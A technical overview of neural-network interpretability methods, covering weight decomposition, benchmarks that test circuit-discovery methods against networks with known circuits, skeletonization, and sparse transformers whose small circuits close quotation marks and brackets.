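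Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended the method to a complete language model. Their training loss has five terms:

| What the term penalises | What it prevents | In the 2025 method? |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between the sum of the pieces and the original weights | Pieces that reproduce the output with weights unlike the model's own | Yes |
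| Change in the output under random gates | A low g for a piece that the model needs | Yes |
| Sum of gᵖ over all pieces | Setting g to 1 for everything | Yes |
| Change in the output under the most damaging r that a search can find | Harmful combinations that random draws miss | No |
| Frequent use of the same piece | One piece that serves two unrelated computations | No |

The 2025 method has a fourth loss, which applies random gates to one matrix at a time because gating all the matrices at once gives a noisy signal. Bushnaq and colleagues instead apply random gates to a random selection of matrices at each step, which covers both the single-matrix case and the case where all are gated together.

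The exponent p affects how importance is shared. For the two copies, the penalty for g = (1, 0) is 1 whatever the exponent, while the penalty for g = (0.5, 0.5) is 0.5 when p is 2 and 1.52 when p is 0.4. Bushnaq and colleagues lower p from 2 to 0.4 during training, because larger values make the early stages easier and smaller values concentrate the importance in fewer pieces.

The penalty on frequent use grows slightly faster than the number of uses. If a piece is fully important at n token positions in a batch, the penalty is proportional to n × log₂(1 + n). Splitting a piece that handles two unrelated computations, with four uses each, into two separate pieces lowers this penalty from 8 × log₂ 9, or 25.4, to 2 × 4 × log₂ 5, or 18.6. The penalty on gᵖ is the same in both cases, so it doesn't favor splitting.

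The 2025 method was a response to problems with gradient estimates. An earlier method used gradient attribution to choose the active pieces, so when the attributions were wrong, training adjusted the wrong pieces. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* groups Mozer and Smolensky's measure with such approximations and replaces them with direct tests of many combinations of pieces. On a toy network that squeezes 40 features into 10 dimensions, the 2025 method's pieces pointed in the same directions as the true columns of the weight matrix and were within about 1% of their length. The earlier method's pieces were about 10% too short.

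### Results on a language model

Bushnaq and colleagues trained a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters and split its 24 weight matrices into 38,912 pieces. Only about 10,000 of these had noticeable importance, and at an average token position, 205 had an importance above zero. The number of pieces in use barely changed when they repeated the procedure with anywhere from half to four times as many pieces, so it seems to depend more on the model than on how many the experimenter makes available.

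The pieces reproduce the model well when all are present, but less well when most are absent. In the table below, the middle column gives the error in predicting the next token, and the last column gives the share of the original training compute at which the model itself had reached the same error.

| Gates | Prediction error | Equivalent share of training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
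| All pieces open | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random gates above g | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only pieces with g above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Gates equal to g | 2.99 | 9.4% |

The increase in error from 2.71 to 2.94 undoes what the model gained from about the last 88% of its training compute, since it had already reached 2.94 after about 12%. The pieces that the method marks as important for each token thus account for the model's basic predictions but miss many of its refinements.

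The split also supports the concern about gating whole heads. In the second layer, one query piece and one key piece together direct attention to recent tokens, and both have substantial weights in several heads. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed the query piece, every head that had attended to recent tokens did so much less. Gating any one of these heads would have affected only part of this behaviour, and would also have affected whatever else that head does.

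### Six pieces or 150

A set of parts can be sufficient for an answer and still leave out most of what the model uses to produce it. Bushnaq and colleagues show this with the sentence "The princess lost her crown." After "lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. They kept the pieces fixed and fitted new importances for this one prediction, once using the importances directly as gates and once also including random and damaging gates. The last three columns give the probability of "her" under each kind of gate.

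| Gates during the fit | Pieces kept | Gates equal to g | Random gates above g | Most damaging gates found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to g | 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| Random and damaging | 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

Four of the six pieces carry information about being female from "princess" to "lost", and the other two detect the verb and raise the probability of a pronoun. The six pieces also produce "her" when "lady" replaces "princess", but the prediction can collapse when other pieces are partly open. According to Bushnaq and colleagues, the six pieces do not suppress other pathways in the model that lead to different words. Fitting with random gates alone gave 14 pieces, and the prediction still collapsed, so random draws were not enough to find the damaging combinations.

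Both sets make "her" more probable than the full model does, because the fit rewards the correct word instead of matching the model's own probabilities. A small circuit that does better than the full model is therefore a warning sign. Bushnaq and colleagues expect the same problem wherever researchers use fitted masks directly to identify circuits. Causal head gating is a partial exception because it compares two fits, one that leaves the irrelevant heads mostly open and one that leaves them mostly closed, but it does not test the uneven combinations in between.

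A second example shows that the settings of the other gates can hide a part's relevance. After "< u , v", the model predicts the closing bracket ">" with a probability of 0.547. Removing a handful of attention output pieces in the second layer from the intact model lowers this to 0.015. Removing the same pieces from a fitted circuit of 158 pieces, with the gates equal to g, leaves the probability at about 1. Under damaging gates, it falls to 0.021, close to the intact model's 0.015.

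However, resistance to every possible combination is too strict a standard. Suppose 100 unused pieces each disturb the output slightly, half by +0.1 and half by −0.1. The disturbances cancel, but a search that closes the gates on only the negative ones shifts the output by 5. Bushnaq and colleagues would not call these pieces important, so when they evaluate a decomposition, they require the search to use the same r for all texts in a batch, which makes it harder to exploit coincidences in a single text. Gates chosen to cause damage may also put the model into states that no real input produces, as unnatural replacement values can.

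Their own decomposition withstands only a limited search. The divergence between its predictions and the original model's was 0.83 after 20 steps, 3.8 after 80 and 40.2 after 320, where 0 would mean identical predictions. They have no firm answer to how much resistance is enough, but they suggest requiring it for the removals that someone might realistically perform on the inputs of interest.

### Cost and meaning

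The methods differ greatly in how much computation they need. Gradient estimates for all parts take about one forward and one backward pass per example. Causal head gating has only one adjustable number per head, and a fit takes minutes even for models with billions of parameters. However, each seed requires three fits, and identifying heads' roles reliably requires several seeds. Splitting the weights takes far more computation. In Bushnaq and colleagues' experiment, the network that predicts the importances has eight layers and about 400 million weights, about six times as many as the language model being explained. So far, its results also come from only one small model.

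The scores also measure different things. A derivative gives the effect of closing one gate slightly in the intact network, where every gate is at 1. A fitted gate describes one combination of parts that works, and its value may not indicate the effect of removing that part alone. In the example with two copies, a fit can give u₁ a gate of 1 even though removing u₁ from the intact network changes nothing. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* likewise notes that a network may compensate for the loss of a piece that counts as causally important.

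A gate also doesn't show what a part contributes. In the bracket example, removing one attention output piece in the last layer destroys the prediction, while removing the others in that layer only lowers the probability from 0.547 to 0.498. Bushnaq and colleagues think this piece mainly sets the typical size of the activity that later parts receive, much like a bias. It appears to be a modern case of the nearly constant unit that Mozer and Smolensky described. Its high importance and the damage from removing it don't distinguish it from a piece that carries information about the bracket.

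## Testing a relevance measure on networks built from known rules

Nobody knows in advance which parts of an ordinary trained network perform a computation, so there is no known answer to check a relevance score against. Researchers can create one by writing a rule, building a network that follows it, and recording which parts implement the rule. A good relevance measure should rank those parts above the rest.

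### From a short program to an answer key

The rules are usually programs in RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing), a small language that Gail Weiss, Yoav Goldberg and Eran Yahav introduced in 2021. Its operations correspond to those of a transformer. An elementwise operation changes the value at each position separately, as an MLP layer does. A select operation marks which positions each position should read from, and an aggregate operation averages the values at those positions. Together, they act as an attention head.

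Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, describe a compiler that turns such programs into transformer weights. Their main example computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x":

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

For the input "x a c x", is_x is 1, 0, 0, 1 and the answer is 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2.

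Tracr first turns the program into a graph with one node per operation and works out which values each operation can produce. It translates elementwise operations into MLP blocks and each select–aggregate pair into an attention head. It then assigns these blocks to layers, gives every variable its own dimensions of the residual stream, and writes out the weight matrices. In the example, the residual stream has 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input, and the other two hold is_x and frac_prevs. Tracr's layers always alternate between attention and MLP, starting with attention, so two of the four have nothing to do:

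| Part | Job | ρ on "x a c x" |
|---|---|---|
| Attention 1 | None | 0 |
| MLP 1 | Computes is_x | 2.33 |
| Attention 2 | Averages is_x over the positions so far | 2.33 |
| MLP 2 | None | 0 |

The last column uses zero ablation and the absolute error. Without MLP 1, is_x is 0 everywhere, so the network outputs 0 at all four positions and the error is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/2.

An answer key can also list edges, the connections along which one part's output reaches another. Including the input and output, the example has six parts, and each can reach every later one through the residual stream. That makes 15 possible edges. The program uses four of them: input to MLP 1, MLP 1 to attention 2, input to attention 2, and attention 2 to output.

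The replacement value affects the result even here. The edge from the input to attention 2 carries the positions, which are the same in every text of a given length. Activation patching between two texts of the same length therefore misses this edge, whereas replacing the positions with zeros reveals it.

### Counting hits and false alarms

To compare a ranking with the key, an experimenter sorts the edges by score and chooses a cut-off. Circuit edges above the cut-off are hits, and other edges above it are false alarms. Suppose that a measure ranks the example's four circuit edges first, second, fourth and eighth:

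| Edges kept | Hits | False alarms | Hit rate (recall) | False-alarm rate | Share of kept edges that are right (precision) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 75% | 9% | 75% |
| 8 | 4 | 4 | 100% | 36% | 50% |
| 15 | 4 | 11 | 100% | 100% | 27% |

Plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at every cut-off gives the ROC curve. If every circuit edge is paired with every edge outside the circuit, the area under the curve (AUROC) is the share of pairs in which the circuit edge ranks higher. In the example this is 39 of 44 pairs, or 0.89. A perfect ranking scores 1, and random rankings average 0.5. A score far below 0.5 can point to a sign error, because reversing the ranking turns a score of 0.2 into 0.8.

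AUROC can be high even when many of the selected edges are wrong. If 15 of 262 edges belong to the circuit, a cut-off that selects all 15 at a false-positive rate of 5% also selects about 12 wrong ones. Precision and recall are therefore also worth reporting, measured when the number of selected edges equals the number in the true circuit.

### Why compiled networks are too easy

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench* that most weights and activations in a compiled network are zero. No two variables share dimensions, whereas ordinary networks appear to pack many features into few dimensions. The idle parts in the example do nothing, so almost any measure, including the size of their weights, separates them from the working parts. The weights are so regular that Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) could train a second model to recover the exact program from them in over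 30% of cases, as reported in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*.

Lindner and colleagues tried to make their networks more realistic by compressing the residual stream into fewer dimensions. The network in the example still worked with 6 dimensions instead of 14. A compressed network that sorts numbers also kept nearly perfect accuracy, but its layers' outputs no longer matched those of the original, so the program no longer described exactly how the network worked. The network had apparently begun to store each token's target position as the size of a single number, instead of using a separate dimension for each position.

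### Training a natural network to keep a known circuit

Gupta and colleagues instead train a new transformer from scratch and force it to use the compiled network's circuit. They assign each working part of the compiled network to a part of the new one, which has extra attention heads that the program does not need. Training then repeats three steps:

1. Pick a working part and two inputs, a base and a source. Run both networks on the base, but give this part the output it has on the source. Penalise any difference between the two networks' answers.
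2. Pick a part of the new network that has no job in the program. Run the new network on the base with this part's output from the source, and penalise any departure from the correct answer for the base.
3. Run the new network normally and penalise wrong answers.

For instance, if the base is "x a c x", the source is "a x c x", and the part is MLP 1, the compiled network uses the source's is_x values of 0, 1, 0, 1 and outputs 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. The new network has to produce the same output, although its input still begins with "x".

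Steps 1 and 3 make up an earlier method, interchange intervention training. Gupta and colleagues added step 2 and call the result strict interchange intervention training. Suppose a network should output 3x + 2 and the assigned part computes this, but two spare parts add x and −x. The spare parts cancel, so the network passes steps 1 and 3. It fails step 2 because swapping the output of either spare part changes the answer. In Gupta and colleagues' experiments, networks trained without step 2 relied on parts outside the intended circuit.

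Swapping one spare part at a time can still miss backups, so for later networks Gupta and colleagues swap a random half of the spare parts together.

InterpBench contains 86 of these networks. The circuits for 85 of them come from RASP programs, and the other is a simplified version of the circuit for the task with two names. Their weights look much more like those of ordinarily trained networks than the weights of compiled networks do. On one task, the weight distribution in one layer had a divergence from that of an ordinarily trained network of 6.87 for the compiled network and 0.16 for the InterpBench network.

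The key is imperfect because step 2 makes a spare part's influence constant across the task's inputs, but not necessarily zero. In a network that compares the numbers of opening and closing tokens, setting a single spare part to zero changed the answer on 75% of inputs for the median part. Gupta and colleagues concede that such results may mean the circuits are not entirely true. The results also reflect the problem of the constant unit, so a measure based on zero ablation will wrongly mark some spare parts as relevant here, an error that a measure based on averages mostly avoids.

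### ACDC and the first comparisons

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) introduced ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), which ablates one edge at a time, working back from the output. If replacing what an edge carries changes the output by less than a set threshold, ACDC permanently deletes the edge. It tests each edge on the network that remains after earlier deletions, so if two edges carry copies of the same signal, it deletes one and must then keep the other.

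The study compared ACDC with the gradient score that Michel and colleagues had used for heads, and with Subnetwork Probing, which fits gates under a penalty. It tested them on compiled networks and on circuits that researchers had worked out by hand. ACDC and Subnetwork Probing recovered most of a hand-analysed circuit, and ACDC recovered the circuits of toy models completely when it used zeros as the replacement value.

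Circuits found by hand are a doubtful standard for testing a relevance measure. Gupta and colleagues checked the circuit for the name task in GPT-2 small by replacing each part's output with its output on another input. Some parts outside the circuit affected the answer more than some parts inside it. Replacing the output of the first MLP layer changed the answer 99.9% of the time, but the hand analysis had not studied that layer. A relevance measure that correctly picked out the layer would have been marked wrong when scored against the circuit.

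The differences between methods were clearer on 16 InterpBench networks. ACDC did significantly better than Subnetwork Probing, although the two had been about equal in earlier tests. Attribution patching with integrated gradients did not differ significantly from ACDC, and plain attribution patching was the worst of the five methods. Gupta and colleagues found that the gradients in these networks were very small, possibly because the networks had been trained until every check succeeded on every validation example. Mozer and Smolensky had encountered a similar problem in 1988, when the derivative of the training error vanished in well-trained networks.

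### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compares methods on four ordinary language models and on one network trained to follow a known circuit for the name task. The ordinary models have no known circuit to check against, so the benchmark keeps between 0.1% and 100% of their edges, gives the rest their values from a partner input, and measures what share of the model's preference for the right answer remains. One of its scores, the circuit–model distance, is the average gap between this share and 1, so lower is better. The table shows results for the name task.

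| Method | AUROC on the known circuit | Distance, GPT-2 small | Distance, Qwen2.5-0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients over activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Attribution patching, average as replacement | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Attribution patching, optimal constant | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Fitted gates | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Attribution patching, matched pairs | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
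| Integrated gradients over inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |

Integrated gradients over inputs did best on average across all tasks. But the table shows that a method can be good at finding a known circuit without being good at preserving a model's behaviour. Attribution patching with averages came second on the known circuit but did poorly on GPT-2 small. Mueller and colleagues expected matched pairs to have an advantage on the language models, since the distance is also computed using partner inputs.

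Exact patching had the best distance on GPT-2 small but ranked the edges of the known circuit worse than chance. Mueller and colleagues suggest this is because they used fewer examples for this slow method, and because the effect of removing edges one by one may not predict the effect of removing many together. A single network is also a small test, judging by the random ranking's score of 0.44.

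A competition later in 2025 used the same benchmark. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on eight methods from three teams. One successful entry averaged the scores of four existing methods. Another recalculated each edge's score on resampled data and dropped edges whose sign was unstable. On the name task in GPT-2 small, the second entry's distance was 0.02, against 0.03 for the integrated-gradient methods. It did much worse on multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1-8B, where its distance was 0.45, against 0.09 for plain attribution patching.

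The averaging entry led on another score, the area under the curve of surviving preference, with 2.43 on GPT-2 small. A score of 1 would match the full model, so the entry's circuits favoured the right answer far more strongly than the model does. A high score is useful for finding the parts that help, but it is also the warning sign Bushnaq and colleagues described. Arad and colleagues list no scores on the known circuit for any entry, so we cannot tell from the competition whether the new methods find true circuits more accurately.

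### The 2026 test on 16 held-out circuits

Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, found that 48 of the 86 networks in InterpBench had circuits that duplicated those of eight others, and set the 48 aside. To add variety, they trained networks on 30 more RASP programs, of which only eight passed their checks. They ended up with 25 networks for choosing settings and 16 for the final test, and no test network matched any of the 25 in program or circuit. The median circuit in the test contained 5.7% of the edges.

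The next table gives results for five existing methods. Precision and recall are medians for selections no larger than the true circuit, and the distance is the mean over the 16 networks.

| Method | Median AUROC | Precision | Recall | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.979 | 0.708 | 0.562 | 0.043 |
| Attribution patching with integrated gradients | 0.975 | 0.583 | 0.583 | 0.054 |
| Plain attribution patching | 0.960 | 0.600 | 0.586 | 0.168 |
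| Subnetwork Probing on edges | 0.855 | 0.500 | 0.473 | 0.047 |
| Subnetwork Probing on parts | 0.848 | 0.500 | 0.362 | 0.138 |

ACDC and integrated gradients perform best, as they did in 2024. When limited to no more edges than the circuit contains, even ACDC missed over 40% of the true edges in the median case, despite an AUROC of 0.979. Subnetwork Probing on edges almost matched ACDC at preserving behaviour but was much worse at identifying the circuit.

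Plain attribution patching did far better in Tan and colleagues' tests than it had in 2024. They used different networks and chose for each method whether to rank edges by signed or absolute scores, and either change may have helped. Attribution patching's mean AUROC was only 0.896, so it still failed on some networks.

They also trained a graph neural network, which passes information between connected edges, to recognise circuit edges from activations and gradients. After training on the 25 networks, it reached a median AUROC of 0.946 on the other 16, or 0.926 when they cut the links between edges. They calculated these figures using ten fixed circuit sizes instead of every possible cut-off. With fixed sizes, integrated gradients had the highest median, ahead of ACDC, so the order of the leading methods depends on how the experimenter draws the ROC curve.

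### Running such a test

A new measure needs to be tested on several networks with different circuits, since repeated tests on the same circuit make the evidence look stronger than it is. It also helps to train several networks on the same program, because comparing their scores would show how much the measure depends on chance differences in training. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, wrote six RASP programs that check whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and two look for duplicates by counting. They used Gupta and colleagues' method to train 100 networks on each program. All 600 networks do the same task with at least 96% accuracy, so the answer key has to come from each network's program rather than from the task.

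The measure should score every edge or part on inputs that exercise the whole program. It then goes through the comparison with the key described above, alongside two baselines:

- Random rankings, repeated many times on each network, show how high a score can be by chance.
- A ranking by weight size tests the objection of Segee and Carter that weights would do as well. For an edge from part s to part t, the relevant matrix is the product of the weights with which s writes to the residual stream and those with which t reads from it. The square root of the sum of its squared entries gives one number per edge.

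Mueller and colleagues include random rankings among the methods they compare, but they do not list weight size, and neither do Gupta and colleagues or Tan and colleagues. Their results therefore do not show whether relevance measures find known circuits better than weight size does. Compiled networks would make weight size look too strong as a baseline, because their idle parts have negligible weights, so the comparison needs networks with natural weights.

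### Concentrated and spread-out computations

A measure can do well on all these networks and still fail on a language model. Strict training concentrates the computation in a few parts by penalising any influence from the others. In InterpBench's network for the name task, swapping the output of the median circuit part changes the answer 99% of the time, while swapping the output of a part outside the circuit almost never does. In GPT-2 small, the corresponding medians for the hand-analysed circuit are 1.4% inside and 0.8% outside, and a measure that works on InterpBench's network may not detect such a small difference. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the computation in GPT-2 small may be more spread out or have more backups.

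Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that their networks are very small and perform only one task each. They reply that the benchmark is a "worst-case analysis", and that a method that cannot find the right circuit in these networks will not give faithful results in the largest language models. Lindner and colleagues similarly call success on compiled networks a minimum bar.

This is a reasonable way to use the tests, but failure is not quite conclusive either. Lindner and colleagues point out that some methods might rely on features that real models have and compiled ones lack. Plain attribution patching may have done poorly in 2024 for a similar reason, if the tiny gradients came from training the test networks to perfection. Before rejecting a measure for failing on such a network, an experimenter should check whether the cause of the failure would also be present in the model of interest.

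## Reducing the network until a rule can be stated

In a process they called skeletonization, Mozer and Smolensky ranked a network's parts by relevance and used the ranking to trim the network until it was simple enough to describe. They trimmed it because the ranking alone does not explain what the network computes.

### The skeletonization loop

1. Train the network until every output lies within a chosen margin of its target.
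2. Compute ρ̂ for every unit that is a candidate for removal.
3. Remove the unit with the lowest ρ̂.
4. Go back to step 1, and stop after a set number of removals.

Recomputing the scores after each removal matters because a unit's relevance depends on which other units are present. When two units carry the same signal, the loop deletes one, and the other's relevance then rises, which protects it from the next cut. Because ρ̂ is a running average, it takes a few updates to show the rise.

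In each experiment, Mozer and Smolensky trimmed either the inputs or the hidden units, though they saw no reason to avoid trimming both. Trimming inputs leads more directly to a rule, because the inputs already have names. If a network has only two inputs left, the experimenter can list its outputs for all four combinations of their values. Hidden units have no names, so the experimenter must first work out what each remaining unit responds to.

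### When to stop

Mozer and Smolensky decided in advance how many units to remove. That works in a demonstration, where the experimenter knows how small the network can get, but not when the size of the answer is part of the question. They pointed out that the loop uses only the order of the scores and ignores their size. If the smallest ρ̂ suddenly rises, the next removal will probably do serious damage. Invented numbers show the pattern:

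| Units left | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest ρ̂ | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.60 |

Going from three units to two looks cheap, but going from two to one does not, so the experimenter would stop at two.

They suggested this but did not test it. Since ρ̂ can be less than a tenth of the true relevance in a saturated network, a low value does not guarantee that removing a unit is harmless. Measuring the true ρ of the next unit to be removed helps guard against this and takes one extra pass through the training set.

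Someone who wants a short rule that covers most cases, as in the task with a rule and an exception, can keep reducing the network after it starts making mistakes.

### Two rules for the same trains

The clearest demonstration uses a puzzle from research on how people learn categories. A set of drawings shows trains, some heading east and some heading west, and seven features describe each train. Two simple rules separate the groups, and each needs only two features:

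| First feature | Second feature | Rule 1: long car and triangular load | Rule 2: open car or white wheels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | East | East |
| Present | Absent | West | East |
| Absent | Present | West | East |
| Absent | Absent | West | West |

Mozer and Smolensky trained a network with seven inputs, one hidden unit and one output. It learned quickly but used nearly all of the inputs, because six of the seven features are partly correlated with the direction of travel. They then ran the loop until two inputs were left. In all 100 runs, the remaining inputs were one of the two pairs that suffice for a rule. Seven features form 21 pairs, so removing inputs at random would succeed 2 times in 21, or 9.5%. Other trimming procedures they tried succeeded in 50% to 90% of runs.

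Some runs ended with the features of rule 1 and others with those of rule 2, although only the random starting weights differed. A single run therefore finds a rule that is sufficient for the training examples, but other rules may be sufficient too. These rules can disagree on new trains. If a new train has an open car but no long car, rule 1 classifies it as westbound and rule 2 as eastbound.

The remedy is to repeat the whole process from new starting weights and collect the different skeletons. If a second rule appeared in one run out of ten, the probability of finding it at least once in 29 runs would be about 95%.

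### Trimming as a way of learning

Two further experiments tested whether trimming helps a network to learn. In the multiplexor task, two control inputs determine which of four data inputs the network's output must copy. Networks that started with four hidden units failed to learn this within 1,000 passes through the training set in 17% of runs. Networks that started with eight and were trimmed to four never failed. They also learned slightly faster, with a median of 45 passes, including the retraining after each cut, compared with 52 for networks that started with four.

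The other task had no rule to find, because Mozer and Smolensky paired 20 random inputs of 20 elements each with random outputs. Networks that started with two hidden units failed to learn the pairs in 17% of runs, compared with 8.3% for networks trimmed from six hidden units to two. On one of the ten sets of pairs, however, the trimmed networks failed more often, in 55% of runs compared with 38%.

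Most of these networks shrank to a third of their hidden units even though their training data contained no regularity. A small network is easier to inspect, but its size is not evidence that a short rule describes it.

### Which network does the rule describe?

The main objection to skeletonization is that retraining changes the weights in each round, so the final rule describes the skeleton, which may work differently from the original network. In the train experiment, for example, the original network used nearly all seven features and did not classify trains by "a long car and a triangular load".

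Suppose a network has three inputs, A, B and C, each 1 or −1, and outputs the majority value. In the training data, A always matches the correct answer, and at most one of B and C differs from it. The experimenter removes B and retrains the network.

| A | B | C | In training data? | Original: majority | B removed, same weights | B removed, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
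| 1 | −1 | 1 | Yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | Yes | 1 | Tie | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | No | −1 | Tie | 1 |

Removing B causes a tie in the third row, which shows that the original network needed B. Retraining removes the tie by making the skeleton rely on A alone. The skeleton now gives the right answer on all the training data, and its rule is "copy A". But the original network doesn't follow this rule, since it gives the opposite answer in the fourth row.

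This objection applies when the aim is to explain a particular trained network, such as a language model that people already use. If the aim is to find a simple rule that sorts the trains, it doesn't matter which network produced the rule.

Mozer and Smolensky found that removing a hidden unit often left every output within the margin even before retraining, which weakens the objection. This surprised them because they had expected a network with spare units to spread its solution over all of them. In such cases the reduced network still has its old weights, and retraining has contributed nothing. An experimenter can check for this by recording the error after each removal, before retraining. If the error rises and retraining then removes the increase, this suggests that the network has learned a new way of doing the task.

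Retraining a pruned transformer can change every remaining head. Budhraja, Pande and colleagues (2020), in *On the weak link between importance and prunability of attention heads*, pruned attention heads from the original transformer design and from BERT. When they fine-tuned the pruned models, the remaining heads all compensated for the lost ones to roughly the same degree. An explanation of the pruned model would therefore describe heads that all differ from those in the original model.

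They also found that knowing which heads were important hardly helped them choose which to prune. They could remove many heads at random with little loss of accuracy. In BERT, favouring the top or the bottom layers made no difference, although earlier work had rated the bottom layers as more important. Sparing the middle layers and avoiding cuts in consecutive layers worked better. Much of the earlier work they tested had inferred importance from a head's position in the network, so the result doesn't count directly against scores such as ρ̂. But it does show that a network staying accurate after pruning is only weak evidence that the pruning followed how the network actually divides computation among its parts.

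### Freezing the weights

Researchers who study circuits avoid the objection by ablating parts without retraining the rest. In the example with three inputs, they would see the tie and conclude that B belongs to the circuit. But the rest of the network cannot adapt to a removal, so the circuit has to keep parts that a retrained skeleton could do without.

Frozen weights do not rule out every false explanation. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) compare interpretability research with brain imaging in 2009, when researchers put a dead salmon in a scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain whose signal predicted the emotions in the pictures. The analysis tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some matched by chance.

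Méloux and colleagues point out that most kinds of interpretability method, including those that intervene on a network, can yield plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have no learned computation to explain. They recommend testing each explanation against explicit alternatives. For a circuit, one such test is to run the same search on an untrained network of the same size. If the search also finds a small circuit that does the task there, it is too permissive. Another test is to use the circuit to predict how the full network will behave on unfamiliar inputs.

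### Training a transformer to have small circuits

Circuits in ordinary, already trained language models tend to be too large to read, so Gao and colleagues at OpenAI changed the training. After every update, they set all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero, and they gradually reduce the number of entries they keep. In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. Pruning a finished network can also select connections by weight size, but here the model can adapt to each cut as training continues. Because each neuron has only a few input and output connections, the model has little room to spread one concept over many neurons.

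The models were trained on Python code. Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two continuations. One task is to choose between "in" and a colon, depending on whether a loop began with "for" or "while". In another, the model must infer from a file's name whether a program will read the file or write to it.

For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could do it. A circuit consists of nodes and edges. A node is a single neuron, a single number inside an attention head, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to one dimension of the residual stream. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. Every node i has a gate that is either fully open or fully closed, depending on an adjustable number τ_i:

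gate_i = 1 if τ_i > 0, otherwise 0
minimise: task error + c × (number of open gates)

The weights stay fixed while gradient descent adjusts the τ values. A gate that jumps from 0 to 1 has no useful slope, so the backward pass uses the slope of a smooth S-shaped curve instead. A node with a closed gate outputs its average over the general training text. Unlike causal head gating, which allows partly open gates, this method gives a definite list of nodes. The final step keeps just enough nodes to reach an error of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% for the correct token.

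At every target error, the fitted gates produced much smaller circuits than the simpler method of keeping the nodes with the highest gradient scores.

Two details of the procedure are reasons for some caution. First, for each combination of model and task, it runs 256 searches to find good settings, which makes it more likely that a small circuit turns up by chance. Second, it keeps the weights frozen but rescales and shifts the circuit's final scores to make its probabilities more accurate, so the circuit's output is not exactly what the frozen parts produce. This is a far smaller change than retraining, but Gao and colleagues say it is unclear whether it is justified in general.

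On average, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than circuits in an ordinary dense model that predicted text equally well. Part of the difference is probably due to measuring size mainly by the number of edges. Nearly every possible connection between two nodes in a dense model counts as an edge, so a dense circuit has more edges than a sparse one with the same number of nodes.

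In the reverse test, removing only the circuit's nodes and leaving the rest of the model intact made performance on the task collapse. The circuits are therefore both sufficient and necessary for the task, at least when averages replace the missing values.

### Closing a quotation mark

The simplest circuit decides whether a string in a program should end with a single or a double quotation mark. It has 12 nodes and 9 edges and works in two steps:

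1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron becomes active at any token that opens a string. A second neuron is positive if the mark is double and negative if it is single.
2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second neuron to the current position. A positive value favours a double mark, and a negative value favours a single one.

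Suppose, for example, that the text has ten tokens, and the opening quotation mark gets an attention score of 8 while the other nine tokens get 0. The softmax then gives the opening mark 99.7% of the attention. If the second neuron's value is +1 at a double opening mark, −1 at a single one, and 0 at every other token, the head outputs 0.997 for a double mark and −0.997 for a single one.

The rule is "find the mark that opened the string and close with the same kind". Each part of it corresponds to particular nodes. The rule from the train experiment was less detailed, since it included the inputs that mattered but not the steps by which the network combined them.

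The rule holds for the texts in the task but may not hold for others. As described, the circuit has no step for choosing between several opening marks. If a text contained an earlier string with the other kind of mark, the head would average the two values, and some other part of the model would have to determine the answer. The two neurons and the two attention channels have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and this circuit uses only nine of them. Gao and colleagues found that some of the nodes, but not all, keep the same meaning across the general training text.

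### A rule that predicts its own failures

A second circuit decides whether to close a list with "]" or "]]", depending on whether the list is inside another list. A programmer would probably count the opening brackets and subtract the closing ones. The model does something cruder:

1. At each opening bracket, a detector becomes active.
2. An attention head attends equally to all tokens so far, so its output is the average of the detector over the whole text.
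3. A second head compares this average with a threshold and favours "]]" if the average is high enough.

The average depends on the number of tokens as well as the number of brackets, so it is possible to work out which texts the model will get wrong. The next table assumes that the detector outputs 1 at an opening bracket and 0 elsewhere, and that the threshold is 0.15.

| Text | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Model's answer | Correct answer |
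|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | ] | ] |
| Nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | ]] | ]] |
| Long nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | ] | ]] |
| Simple list after a comment with two stray brackets | 3 | 15 | 0.20 | ]] | ] |

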